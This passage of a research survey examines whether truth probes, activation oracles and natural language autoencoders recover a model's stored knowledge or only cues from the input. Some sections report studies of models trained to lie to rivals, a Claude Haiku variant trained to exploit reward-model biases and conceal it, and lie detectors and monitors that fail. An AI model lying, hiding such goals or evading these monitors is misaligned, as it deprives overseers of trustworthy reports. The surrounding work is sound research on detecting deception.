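Some influence from the prompt is reasonable. If a prompt says that four children are playing in water, a model should assign a higher probability to the statement that they are wet. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured whether probes respond to such premises as they should. They used statements about pictures the model had not been given, and school science facts that it might have stored. Each prompt called a premise "correct" or "incorrect" before presenting the statement.

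The premise effect is the probability the probe gives the statement after an affirmed premise, minus the probability without a premise. One error score adds up the effects that go the wrong way, such as a supporting premise that lowers the probability. Four others divide an unwanted change by the premise effect:

- E1 is the change when random characters replace the premise.
- E2 is the change when an unrelated premise replaces it.
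- E3 is how far a negated premise still moves the probability in the same direction as the affirmed one.
- E4 is the difference between affirming the premise and negating it.

E3 should be zero for a model that goes by what the prompt says about a premise, because calling a supporting premise incorrect shouldn't make the statement more likely. A model that instead uses its own judgment of the premise, ignoring what the prompt says about it, should have an E4 of zero. No model can score zero on both, since the two errors add up to at least one. Suppose a statement scores 0.5 alone, 0.8 after an affirmed premise and 0.6 after a negated one. Then E3 is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, and E4 is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

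The table shows the average probabilities from a probe on Llama 2 7B that Schouten and colleagues had trained on statements without premises.

| Premise in the prompt | Science facts | Unseen pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Supporting, called correct | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Supporting, called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Contradicting, called correct | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Contradicting, called incorrect | 0.41 | 0.28 |

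The probe responded strongly to premises, although it was trained without them. On science facts, negating a premise removed much of its effect. The remaining effect could come from stored knowledge, since a model that knows New York is in the northern hemisphere may keep using that fact even when the prompt negates it.

That explanation doesn't work for the pictures, because the model had no stored knowledge of what they showed. A supporting description still raised the probability slightly more when the prompt labelled it incorrect. The probe apparently responded to the related words, not to whether the prompt presented the description as correct. Another probe hardly responded to the premises but still classified 63% of the picture statements correctly, probably by using clues in the statements' wording.

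Irrelevant text also had a large effect. On science facts, the probe in the table had an E1 of 1.04 and an E2 of 0.90, so random characters moved the probability about as much as a relevant premise. Some of these ratios may be high only because the relevant premise had little effect. Training the probe on prompts with premises reduced the scores to 0.52 and 0.58, still more than half the effect of a relevant premise.

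Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this direction when it draws inferences. In Llama 2 13B, they shifted the activations for an affirmed premise towards "false", without changing the text. Statements that followed from the premise became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and statements that contradicted it became more probable. So the direction is at least partly involved in the inference. If the direction also responds to random characters, those characters may affect some of the model's inferences.

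### Setting the prompt against memory

Tighidet and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from the weights. They first asked each model to complete a sentence such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of". They counted whatever the model wrote as its stored answer, even if it was false. This definition suits a study of where answers come from, but it also counts guesses as stored knowledge.

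They then contradicted the stored answer with a false statement, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", and repeated the unfinished sentence after it. They chose the false answers from other answers to the same relation, taking ones that the model considered least likely. If the model continued with "Japan", they labelled the answer as coming from the prompt, and if it repeated its original answer, as coming from memory. They discarded all other replies. The labels are fairly reliable because the two sources lead to different answers, and a model is unlikely to write "Japan" here unless the prompt suggests it.

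A linear classifier predicted the source from the activations with up to 87% accuracy in Pythia-1.4B, where guessing would score 50%. It was most accurate on the last word of the relation in the repeated sentence. Tighidet and colleagues tested it on kinds of relation absent from its training data, so it can't have relied only on differences between kinds of relation, such as models following the prompt more often about religion than about geography.

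The classifier also can't have used the overall form of the prompt, because every prompt contained a false statement followed by the same unfinished sentence. But it may have used the subjects' names, because the models kept their stored answers more often for subjects that appeared frequently in a large body of training text. A classifier that recognised familiar names could therefore predict the source of an answer without detecting which source the model was using.

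As a control, Tighidet and colleagues trained the same classifier on the first token of the prompt, and it did no better than chance. This is a weak test of the name explanation, since the first token of "Harney County" may be only "Har", and the false answer comes later. The classifier could already predict the source at the false answer, before the repeated sentence. Tighidet and colleagues see this as a way to detect conflicts early, but it also suggests that some of the signal reflects the input rather than the choice.

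A text-only baseline would measure this by predicting the source from the names alone. Singh and colleagues ran one on a similar task, and it did slightly better than the model they were testing. Another limit is that the labels exist only when the prompt and memory disagree. If both give Paris, the answer's source is unknown, so nobody can check whether the classifier is right.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far added text rotates the direction separating true answers from false ones. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, passages that contradicted stored knowledge rotated it by 13 to 22 degrees more than various kinds of random text did. Passages that agreed with stored knowledge rotated it by anywhere from 10 degrees less than random text to 2.5 degrees more. Evidently, contradiction has an effect beyond that of added text. However, the researchers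 told the models which answer to give, so the direction may partly represent the assigned answer rather than what the model believes.

### Conversations that reverse the probe

A truth direction can reverse during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two wrong answers. Afterward, the probe scored wrong answers to other questions as more factual than right ones.

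Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. So they added opposite-day prompts to the training data, where a direction would do well only if it worked on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. They tested the new probe on two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

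| Questions | Model's accuracy before | Model's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, consciousness conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| General facts, chakras conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The probe's scores followed the same pattern, changing little for general facts but reversing for questions about the subject of the conversation. A different model had written the replies in the original conversation about consciousness, but the result was similar when Gemma wrote its own. When the conversation was an argument between two copies of a model, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. CCS was even less stable, and after a long conversation it often did worse than chance, even on general facts.

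Conversations don't change a model's weights, so a score that reverses during one must depend on something other than stored knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model was playing a role. Stories about a civilisation inside the Sun or a conscious language model had much less effect than conversations in which the model took part, which supports this explanation. Asking the model to criticise its earlier replies also moved the chakra scores part of the way back.

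Role-play doesn't always have this effect. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people from the past. A model playing Darwin, for example, might assert that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. Instructions and worked examples changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe's scores for such claims. Still, when instructions set the role, scores in all 15 roles fell less for false claims the person would have believed than for false claims the person would have rejected.

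It isn't clear why the two studies differ. Sturgeon and colleagues put the claims in the user's message, where the model doesn't have to endorse them, while Lampinen and colleagues read the activations on the model's own "Yes" or "No". But Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the claims in the model's turn. The studies also used different models, probes and ways of setting up the role.

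### The true answer and the expected answer

The opposite-day problem can arise in any probe trained only on honest conversations. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) rewarded Gemma 2 9B for telling a secret bit (0 or 1) to allies and giving rivals the opposite. The trained model lied to rivals every time. In conversations with allies, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so if a probe is trained only on those, we can't tell from the training data which one it has learned.

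Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed. On conversations with rivals, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006, while one trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The first score alone could wrongly suggest that the model had stopped representing the truth when it learned to lie.

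The second probe had about twice as much training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating truth from the expected answer. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may have read a copy of it. In a separate test, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, and a probe could read it only in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. The bit still came from the prompt, not from stored knowledge.

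Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used ordinary facts instead. To establish the model's answers when the prompt gives no reason to lie, they asked each question five times under a standard assistant prompt and kept only those that the model answered correctly. They then had the model answer as someone who denies the fact, such as a flat-earther.

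In the simplest test, true answers came with the assistant prompt and false ones with the flat-earther prompt, so a probe could do well just by recognising the prompt. Another test therefore placed both answers after the flat-earther prompt. In a further test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction that the wrong answer followed. The model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B.

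| How the probe was trained | Different prompts | Same false-persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| On honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| On true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two probes that had looked good fell below chance when both answers followed the same prompt. After a flat-earther prompt, the true answer is less likely text than the false one, so these probes may have been tracking likelihood or obedience. The last probe, the researchers' own, scored perfectly on obedience, which is unsurprising because its training data included cases where obeying required a false answer. Its score of 0.976 on the personas is more informative because it was not trained on any personas.

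There are probably other confounders. On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe scored nearly perfectly on obedience and on similar tests of likelihood and persona belief. When both answers followed the same persona prompt, it scored only 0.171.

Repeating an answer may also raise its probe score. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and then asked the model to answer again. The probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 trivia questions that the model got wrong both times. The pattern held for new questions on this model and had some support from Llama 3 8B, but it didn't hold on four other models.

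The same experiments show how easily a user can supply the model's answer. Of 81 errors that remained when the question was asked again, repeating it up to the fifth turn corrected two. Stating the right answer corrected 75 to 95%, depending on the wording. Stating a plausible wrong answer also overturned many right ones.

### When a change is an update

If a probe's score changes with the prompt, whether that is an error depends on what the probe is meant to measure. A probe for stored knowledge should give "Oslo is the capital of Norway" the same score whatever the prompt says, but a probe for the model's current estimate should respond to evidence in the prompt, such as a description of a picture. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) makes a related distinction between factual correctness and faithfulness to a supplied text, so an answer that follows a false passage is faithful but incorrect.

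On either reading, "Banana" and random characters should have no effect. The chakras conversation is nearly as clear, because calling oneself a god isn't evidence about chakras. The Alice example is harder to classify, because an expert's opinion is some evidence about a review, though it shouldn't outweigh the review itself.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests defining a model's belief, in a neutral context, as its disposition to answer consistently. This definition doesn't settle whether the belief persists in other contexts. To test that, experimenters could compare prompts that deny facts the model has stored with prompts that deny invented facts it can't have stored. For example, one prompt could deny that Oslo is the capital of Norway, and another could deny that an invented city is the capital of an invented country. In this version of the two-by-two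 comparison, the invented facts replace the reference model.

| What the score reflects | Stored fact, after the denial | Invented fact, after the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge only | No change | No change |
| The prompt only | Large fall | Large fall |
| Stored knowledge weighed against the prompt | Small fall | Large fall |

The experimenters would also need unrelated premises of the same length, to measure how much any added text changes the score. They would need prompts that reward a wrong answer as well, to separate truth from the expected answer. Without those prompts, a large drop in the score could mean either that the model represented the denial as true or that it predicted an answer that repeats the denial.

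Schouten and colleagues' two datasets come close to this comparison, because the model could have stored the science facts but not the contents of the pictures. A model that combined the prompt with stored knowledge sensibly should have responded more to premises about the pictures. Instead, an affirmed supporting premise raised the probability by 0.17 for pictures and 0.28 for science facts. This is only weak evidence against sensible updating, because the researchers trained a separate probe for each dataset and the science prompts also included a question and often several premises.

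## Reading stored facts out of activations

A truth probe answers only one fixed question, whereas a verbalizer can answer any question about a target model's activations. With a reliable verbalizer, an auditor wouldn't need to rely on the target's own answers. However, it is hard to tell whether a correct answer came from the target or from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

### How activations enter a verbalizer

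A verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token. The experimenter either replaces the verbalizer's own vector for that token with an activation from the target or adds the activation to that vector. The verbalizer then continues the text as usual.

Patchscopes (2024) does this without training. The experimenter takes a single activation, often from the last token of the target's input, puts it in place of x in a phrase such as "The currency of x", and lets the verbalizer complete the phrase. This works best if the verbalizer is a copy of the target, because different models encode information differently.

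LatentQA, also from 2024, trains the verbalizer on questions whose answers the researchers know. For example, they instruct the target to talk like a pirate, record its activations during a conversation, and train the verbalizer to describe how the assistant talks using only those activations. The verbalizer usually receives one activation for each token of the text.

Activation oracles add more varied training. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples, of which 64,000 were LatentQA questions and 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is negative. In the other 600,000, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The oracle's prompt contains one question mark for each activation, followed by the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target's activation v to the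 oracle's own activation h at each question mark, rescaled to the same length:

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

The rescaling lets one oracle read activations from different layers without adjustment. All the oracle's training activations came from ordinary models. To examine a fine-tuned copy, the researchers give its activations to the same oracle, which has had no chance to learn the copy's new facts.

### Answers from the text or from the verbalizer

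Suppose the target is given the text "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer answers "Pakistan" when asked which country the speaker comes from. The target may have stored that fact. But the verbalizer may instead have recovered the name through text inversion and guessed Pakistan because the name is common there, which it could do with any target that had been given the name.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested both parts of this explanation in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first posted in September 2025. They began with six sets of questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. Llama 3.1 8B was both the target and the verbalizer. As a text-only baseline, they gave the same model the target's input and the question, without activations.

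They also trained a separate copy of Llama to reconstruct the target's input from its activations. With an activation for every token, it recovered sentences almost word for word, including "released in the United States on May 2, 2003". With a single activation, the best inversion model kept the structure but lost details such as the date, which became September 23, 2003. Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. The table gives average accuracy over the six sets.

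| What the answering model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Activations for all tokens (LatentQA-trained verbalizer) | 0.64 |
| The original text | 0.64 |
| Text reconstructed from all activations | 0.64 |
| One activation (Patchscopes), best of 32 outputs | 0.38 |
| Text reconstructed from one activation | 0.31 |
| One activation (Patchscopes), one output | 0.10 |

The target, the verbalizer and the text-only baseline were all versions of the same model, so they had stored much the same facts about currencies and athletes. Even a verbalizer that read those facts perfectly from the target would have tied with the baseline at about 0.64. Li and colleagues argue that a verbalizer with access to privileged knowledge, meaning information available only from the target's internals, should have beaten the baseline. That doesn't follow here, because these questions can't distinguish reading the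 target's knowledge from answering independently.

The verbalizer needed something from the activations, since the wording of the questions alone doesn't reveal the answers. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral, a model from a different family, to read Llama's activations, it scored 0 on currencies and at most 0.20 on the other sets. For example, it placed paella in Japan. Ministral had the knowledge, since it answered 85% of the currency questions correctly from the text, but it apparently couldn't recover the input from the activations.

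The results were less consistent on individual sets. The trained verbalizer beat the original text on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and playing positions (0.66 against 0.59), and it beat the reconstructed text by similar margins. It might have read something in the activations that the text doesn't supply. But the scoring could also explain the difference, because an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. LatentQA training teaches a verbalizer to be brief, while an ordinary chat model may still be introducing its answer at that point.

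*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses text inversion deliberately. One model reconstructs the text from an activation, and a second model, which receives only the reconstruction, answers questions. Any knowledge the second model adds to the reconstruction therefore comes from the second model itself, not from the activation.

### Invented people

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a set of 72 invented people, to separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. The researchers fine-tuned the target on about 500 biographies and interviews per person but didn't train the verbalizer on these texts. This reverses the usual reference-model design because here the verbalizer lacks the facts.

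PersonaQA has three versions:

- In the original version, the details fit the names. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the researchers reassigned the details at random, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, the names and details are all made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes a sport called zephyrball.

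The target read only "My name is" and the person's name. The table shows how often each method gave the right country.

| Version | Name only, no activations | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In Li and colleagues' tests, the trained verbalizer scored 0.72 on the original target but only 0.03 on the shuffled one, which had trained on just as many biographies. Nearly all of the 0.72 must therefore have depended on the match between names and countries. The original version alone would have made the verbalizer look impressive, because it scored twice as high as a model that saw only the name, and the people didn't exist before the experiment. The name-only model's lower score probably reflects long-winded answers again, not a worse ability to guess.

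A second check supports this. Li and colleagues graded the verbalizer's answers about the shuffled target against the original countries, which that target had never learned, and the verbalizer scored 0.94. It had recovered the names and gave the countries that people with such names usually come from. It is unclear why this score is higher than the original 0.72.

The fall from 0.03 to 0.00 is less informative. Shuffled people still come from real countries, so a verbalizer with no information about them will occasionally name the right one by chance, but it is unlikely to produce Veloria that way. The fantasy version is also a very hard test, because the verbalizer must produce a word it has never encountered, using only an activation. A verbalizer that correctly detected that Gravos Brixuna came from somewhere fictional would still score zero.

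The target had stored the fantasy facts. When Li and colleagues gave it openings such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", it completed them with 86% accuracy for countries and at least 50% for every other detail, while an untrained copy scored zero. However, "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does little to prompt a model to retrieve "Veloria". The fact may have stayed in the weights without affecting the activations that the verbalizer received, much as the Taboo models' words were hard to find when nobody asked for a hint. A failure on PersonaQA can therefore mean that the verbalizer couldn't read the fact or that the activations didn't contain it.

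### How many answers count as one

Patchscopes appeared to do better on the shuffled version for some details, scoring 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games. These scores depend on an unusual rule, under which a question counted as correct if any of 32 outputs contained the answer. The researchers produced these outputs by inserting each activation into each of the verbalizer's 32 layers in turn.

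Guessing can raise scores under this rule. A model with a 1% chance of being right on each of 32 independent attempts will be right at least once 27.5% of the time. Li and colleagues tested the effect by asking an ordinary Llama each question 32 times without giving it any activations. It scored 0.19 on both sports and board games, and zero on food and drink, where Patchscopes also scored close to zero. The number of popular board games is limited, so 32 attempts will often include the right one.

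Patchscopes scores also varied with how the tests were run. The average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the six standard question sets one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors. A ten-point difference between two verbalizers may therefore be no larger than the variation caused by the test setup.

### When only the verbalizer knows

Li and colleagues next gave the verbalizer some of the missing knowledge. They made a larger fantasy version with 200 people and no more than ten possible answers for each detail. The target learned about all 200 people, but the verbalizer learned about only 160 before its LatentQA training, and the researchers tested it on the other 40. The verbalizer now knew words such as "Veloria" but had never read about the people in the test.

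Its scores rose from zero to between 0.15 and 0.33, depending on the detail, averaging 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may have to learn from the same kind of data as the target before it can describe what the target knows. But learning the ten possible answers also makes guessing much easier. Random guessing would score 0.10, and always choosing the most common answer could score more. With only 40 people, a score of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.07.

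A linear probe trained on the same target's activations did no better, averaging 0.25. The probe was too weak for this score to show the limit of what the activations contain, although probe scores are often taken as a rough ceiling. It was trained on examples from only 160 people, each described by 4,096 numbers, and its training algorithm ran for only five iterations. It also read only one activation per person. Scores for countries were also low because the target had learned only about 20% of them, compared with 91% of favourite foods.

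In the reverse test, only the verbalizer had been trained on facts about the fantasy people. The target was an ordinary Llama, so its activations could contain their names but none of their details. The trained verbalizer still gave the right answer for 12% of countries and 45% of foods, and averaged 27% over the six details. Patchscopes, again with 32 attempts, averaged 37%.

Li and colleagues say that a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. Ideally, it would have indicated that the target lacked the facts, though a verbalizer forced to choose among ten answers would get some right by chance. The verbalizer's correct answers can't have come from the target, so an auditor who saw only those answers would have wrongly concluded that the target had learned the facts.

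The 27% shouldn't be subtracted from the earlier 24%, because the verbalizer had learned about the people in the reverse test but not about those in the earlier one. A full two-by-two comparison would use the same people throughout and vary independently whether the target had learned about them and whether the verbalizer had.

### What activation oracles recovered

In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues responded to the first version of this paper by testing their activation oracles on shuffled people. The original dataset wasn't public, so they built their own, with 100 people and 500 texts about each. As before, the target model's input was only "My name is" and a name. On the three open models, an untrained verbalizer answered about 5% of open-ended questions correctly, and the fully trained oracle answered about 14%. On Claude Haiku 3.5, an older Anthropic model, the oracle reached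 35%.

Guessing from the names can't explain these scores. The shuffling left nobody with their original detail, so an oracle that guessed Egypt for Ahmed Hassan would do slightly worse than one that guessed at random. Text inversion can't explain the scores either, because the recovered text contains only the name.

It is harder to rule out that the oracle was guessing popular answers. Many of the details belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so guessing one of those would be right 3 to 5% of the time. But some details, such as football, were presumably much more common. Training might have taught the oracle to give short, typical answers to questions about favourite sports, which could make it score higher than an untrained verbalizer even if it read nothing from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if the right detail appeared anywhere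 in it, which favours an oracle that mentions several details.

A better baseline would run the same oracle on activations from the original model, which had read the same names but never learned about the people. Any score above that baseline would have to come from the fine-tuning. Without this baseline, the 14% is modest evidence that the oracle read stored facts. The 35% is stronger evidence, since guessing popular answers would score that high only if those answers were very common. But the Haiku oracle also differed in how the researchers trained it and inserted activations, and versions with narrower training did about as well, so the result doesn't show that varied training caused the higher score.

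Karvonen and colleagues offer two reasons why the scores might be low even if the oracles work well. First, Li and colleagues' probe also reached only 25%, though its weaknesses make it a poor guide to what a better reader could achieve. Second, the target models' own knowledge was brittle. They answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Maria Silva's favourite sport is hockey, they scored only about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

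The second reason is more convincing. The targets had evidently stored the facts, since they could not have answered 80% of open questions by guessing. But they could use the facts only when a question resembled their training, and a name alone may not be enough for the activations to encode the person's favourite sport. If so, an oracle that read every activation perfectly would still miss many facts.

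On the yes-or-no questions, the oracles did better than the Llama and Qwen targets. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that oracles may access information that a model cannot easily use. But the oracles had trained on 336,000 yes-or-no questions, so they may simply have been better at answering them. Comparing them with targets given the same training would be fairer.

Text inversion affects training as well as testing. Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle given activations for the whole passage could answer many of the yes-or-no training questions by recovering the text, so they gave it only a single activation in two-thirds of those examples. This makes the shortcut harder but doesn't remove it. The 600,000 prediction examples also directly reward an oracle for recovering neighbouring text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes controlling for text inversion as the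 main difficulty in evaluating oracles.

### Descriptions without a question

A question can suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no question and doesn't require anyone to know in advance what an activation contains. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models. A verbalizer receives one activation and writes a short description of it, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description. The researchers train the two models together to make the recovered activation as close as possible to the original.

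Their clearest example is an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any and before anything in the prompt obviously suggested it. If the researchers had asked an oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, it might have said yes because the question suggested it, but the NLA received no such hint. The researchers later found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English and left the answers in other languages.

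NLAs still have both of the problems that Li and colleagues identified. Quoting the input can help the reconstructor, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions sometimes do this. They point out that an NLA can't copy everything, because it trains on texts longer than the 500 tokens allowed for a description. But a description could easily reproduce a short prompt such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz" in full. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model given the whole input would probably do well on all five of their main tests, which they use to compare NLAs with one another.

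The verbalizer can also add knowledge of its own. It described one text about Korea's Joseon dynasty as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's official annals, but the text didn't mention them. It could have detected only the subject and supplied a famous source from memory. Such errors are common. In the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details were. Stored facts are mostly details, so this seriously limits the verbalizer's usefulness for reading them.

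Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee accurate descriptions. NLA training starts from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking as it reads a text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes training an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B that started from deliberately false guesses instead. Although 99.3% of this NLA's claims were implausible, it explained 68% of the variation in activations, compared with 70% for a normal NLA. Both usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for much of the reconstruction. Only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were judged plausible, so it wasn't reliable either, and the much larger Opus NLA may be less vulnerable.

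Researchers disagree about whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. One reason may be that training barely penalizes small errors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a monitor model that used NLA descriptions to choose between accounts of an activation. The monitor always rejected accounts of other activations, but it chose the true account over a fluent one with one to four false claims only 56 to 64% of the time.

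Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran the text-only comparison that the earlier NLA tests lacked. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen received either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the request.

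The descriptions therefore gave Qwen information that it didn't work out when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text did contain clues to the bloggers' ages. Qwen had apparently inferred the ages from the writing without being able to report them, which makes this a case of in-context inference rather than stored knowledge. The NLA's verbalizer might also have made some of these inferences itself.

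Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to testing stored facts with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught Haiku to exploit those biases and hide this. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, even for prompts as general as "What is your hidden goal?" The documents weren't in the NLA's training data, and the prompts didn't mention them.

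However, the researchers had built the NLA from the same fine-tuned Haiku, so the verbalizer had stored the study too and might have named it from memory. In PersonaQA, a verbalizer that had stored facts about the people could give the answers even when the target model hadn't. This hardly affects an audit of whether Haiku had learned about the study, because the verbalizer's knowledge came from Haiku's weights, but it greatly weakens the evidence that Haiku's activations represented the study as it answered.

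Using the NLA on an ordinary Haiku would show how often it names the study without information about it from the target. In the opposite arrangement, an NLA built from an ordinary model is used on a fine-tuned copy, so the verbalizer doesn't know what the copy learned in fine-tuning. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement on Taboo models, and the descriptions still named the secret words.

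## Holding the visible text fixed while the model's state changes

A verbalizer that can reconstruct a text from a model's activations may be answering questions from that text alone. An experimenter can test whether it uses anything else by running the target model on the same words twice, with different text before them each time. A model's activations on each token depend on everything before it, so the activations on the shared words will differ between the two runs. A verbalizer that reads those differences can give different answers for each run, which it couldn't do if it recovered only the shared words.

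This control is incomplete because activations also carry traces of earlier words. An oracle may change its answer because it recovered some of those words, without detecting anything the target inferred from them. Ruling this out requires two targets that receive the same full text but have different weights. This comparison also tests stored knowledge more directly, since only the weights can explain a difference in the oracle's answers.

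### Problems with a number missing

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the first version on Qwen3-32B, using the activation oracle that Karvonen and colleagues had released for it. They wrote 25 problems, each in a complete and an incomplete form. For example, the complete form might give a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete form only its floor area. From Qwen's written reasoning they took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", which don't reveal whether the problem was complete. They then asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

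| Problem | Words at the reading point | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Qwen's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | Qwen's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

When the words were the same, the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 pairs, and judging by the percentages, the one change was in the wrong direction. The oracle also never named the missing detail. In the first two rows, it reported a gap more often when there was one, but that 19-point difference presumably came from the wording of Qwen's reasoning.

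The failure has two other possible explanations. The activations on such a bland phrase may not represent the missing number at all, which a probe trained on them would have helped to check. A yes-or-no classification can also hide a change in confidence. If the oracle's probability of "yes" rose from 60% to 75%, its answer would still be "yes".

In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before Qwen wrote it. The oracle output "10" or "12" whether the right answer was −8,369 or 138. Qwen may be unable to solve such long expressions without written reasoning, in which case the oracle had no right answer to read. But the oracle gave the same wrong answers for 1 + 1.

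### Why the model changed its mind

Reasoning models often stop, write "Wait" and reconsider, which researchers call backtracking. Jakkli and colleagues collected about 2,300 places where Qwen did this or changed its approach, choosing points where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. In one case, Qwen had just concluded that the result should be −4006, and the oracle received only the activations on that number.

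About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. The researchers then removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text without activations, which left roughly 100 answers, or about 5%.

This filter can wrongly remove answers that the oracle read from the activations if the text also suggested them, and it can wrongly keep answers that a better text-only model, or the same one on a second attempt, would have got right. It also checks only the oracle's successes. If the text-only model was right in another 100 cases where the oracle was wrong, the two would be equally accurate, and the surviving answers might just be the ones on which the oracle guessed better.

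In a further comparison, a language model that saw only the words at the reading point got 0 of 181 cases right. When it also saw the original problem, it got 51 right. Jakkli and colleagues report that the oracle beat both, but the comparison was probably unfair to the text-only model. If the 51 are also out of 181, the text-only model scored 28% with the problem, well above the oracle's 10% over all the cases, so the 181 were presumably cases that the oracle was already known to have answered well.

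To test more directly what the oracle was using, the researchers took cases where it had named the right reason and edited the earlier reasoning to contain a different mistake, leaving the words at the reading point unchanged. The oracle correctly changed its answer in 8 of the 15 edited cases, kept its old answer in 5 and gave a wrong new answer in 2.

In all eight cases where the oracle's answer changed correctly, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before the reading point. In one case, Qwen checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity in the original text and by looking at the last digit in the edited text. The oracle read the same full stop and "Wait" in both versions. Its answer mentioned algebraic identities for the original and, for the edited version, described the model as unsure of the digits beyond the last one. But the edited text contained, just before those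 tokens, a statement that the check covered only the units digit.

The oracle must have used the activations here, because it couldn't have learned about digits from the words at the reading point. It may have recovered only the phrase "units digit", though, and not Qwen's doubt about the check. The repeated keywords aren't strong evidence that it missed the doubt, because an oracle that detected the doubt would probably mention digits too. Moving the edit several paragraphs back, with identical text in between, would give a clearer result because the oracle couldn't rely on nearby keywords.

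### Where the oracle did better

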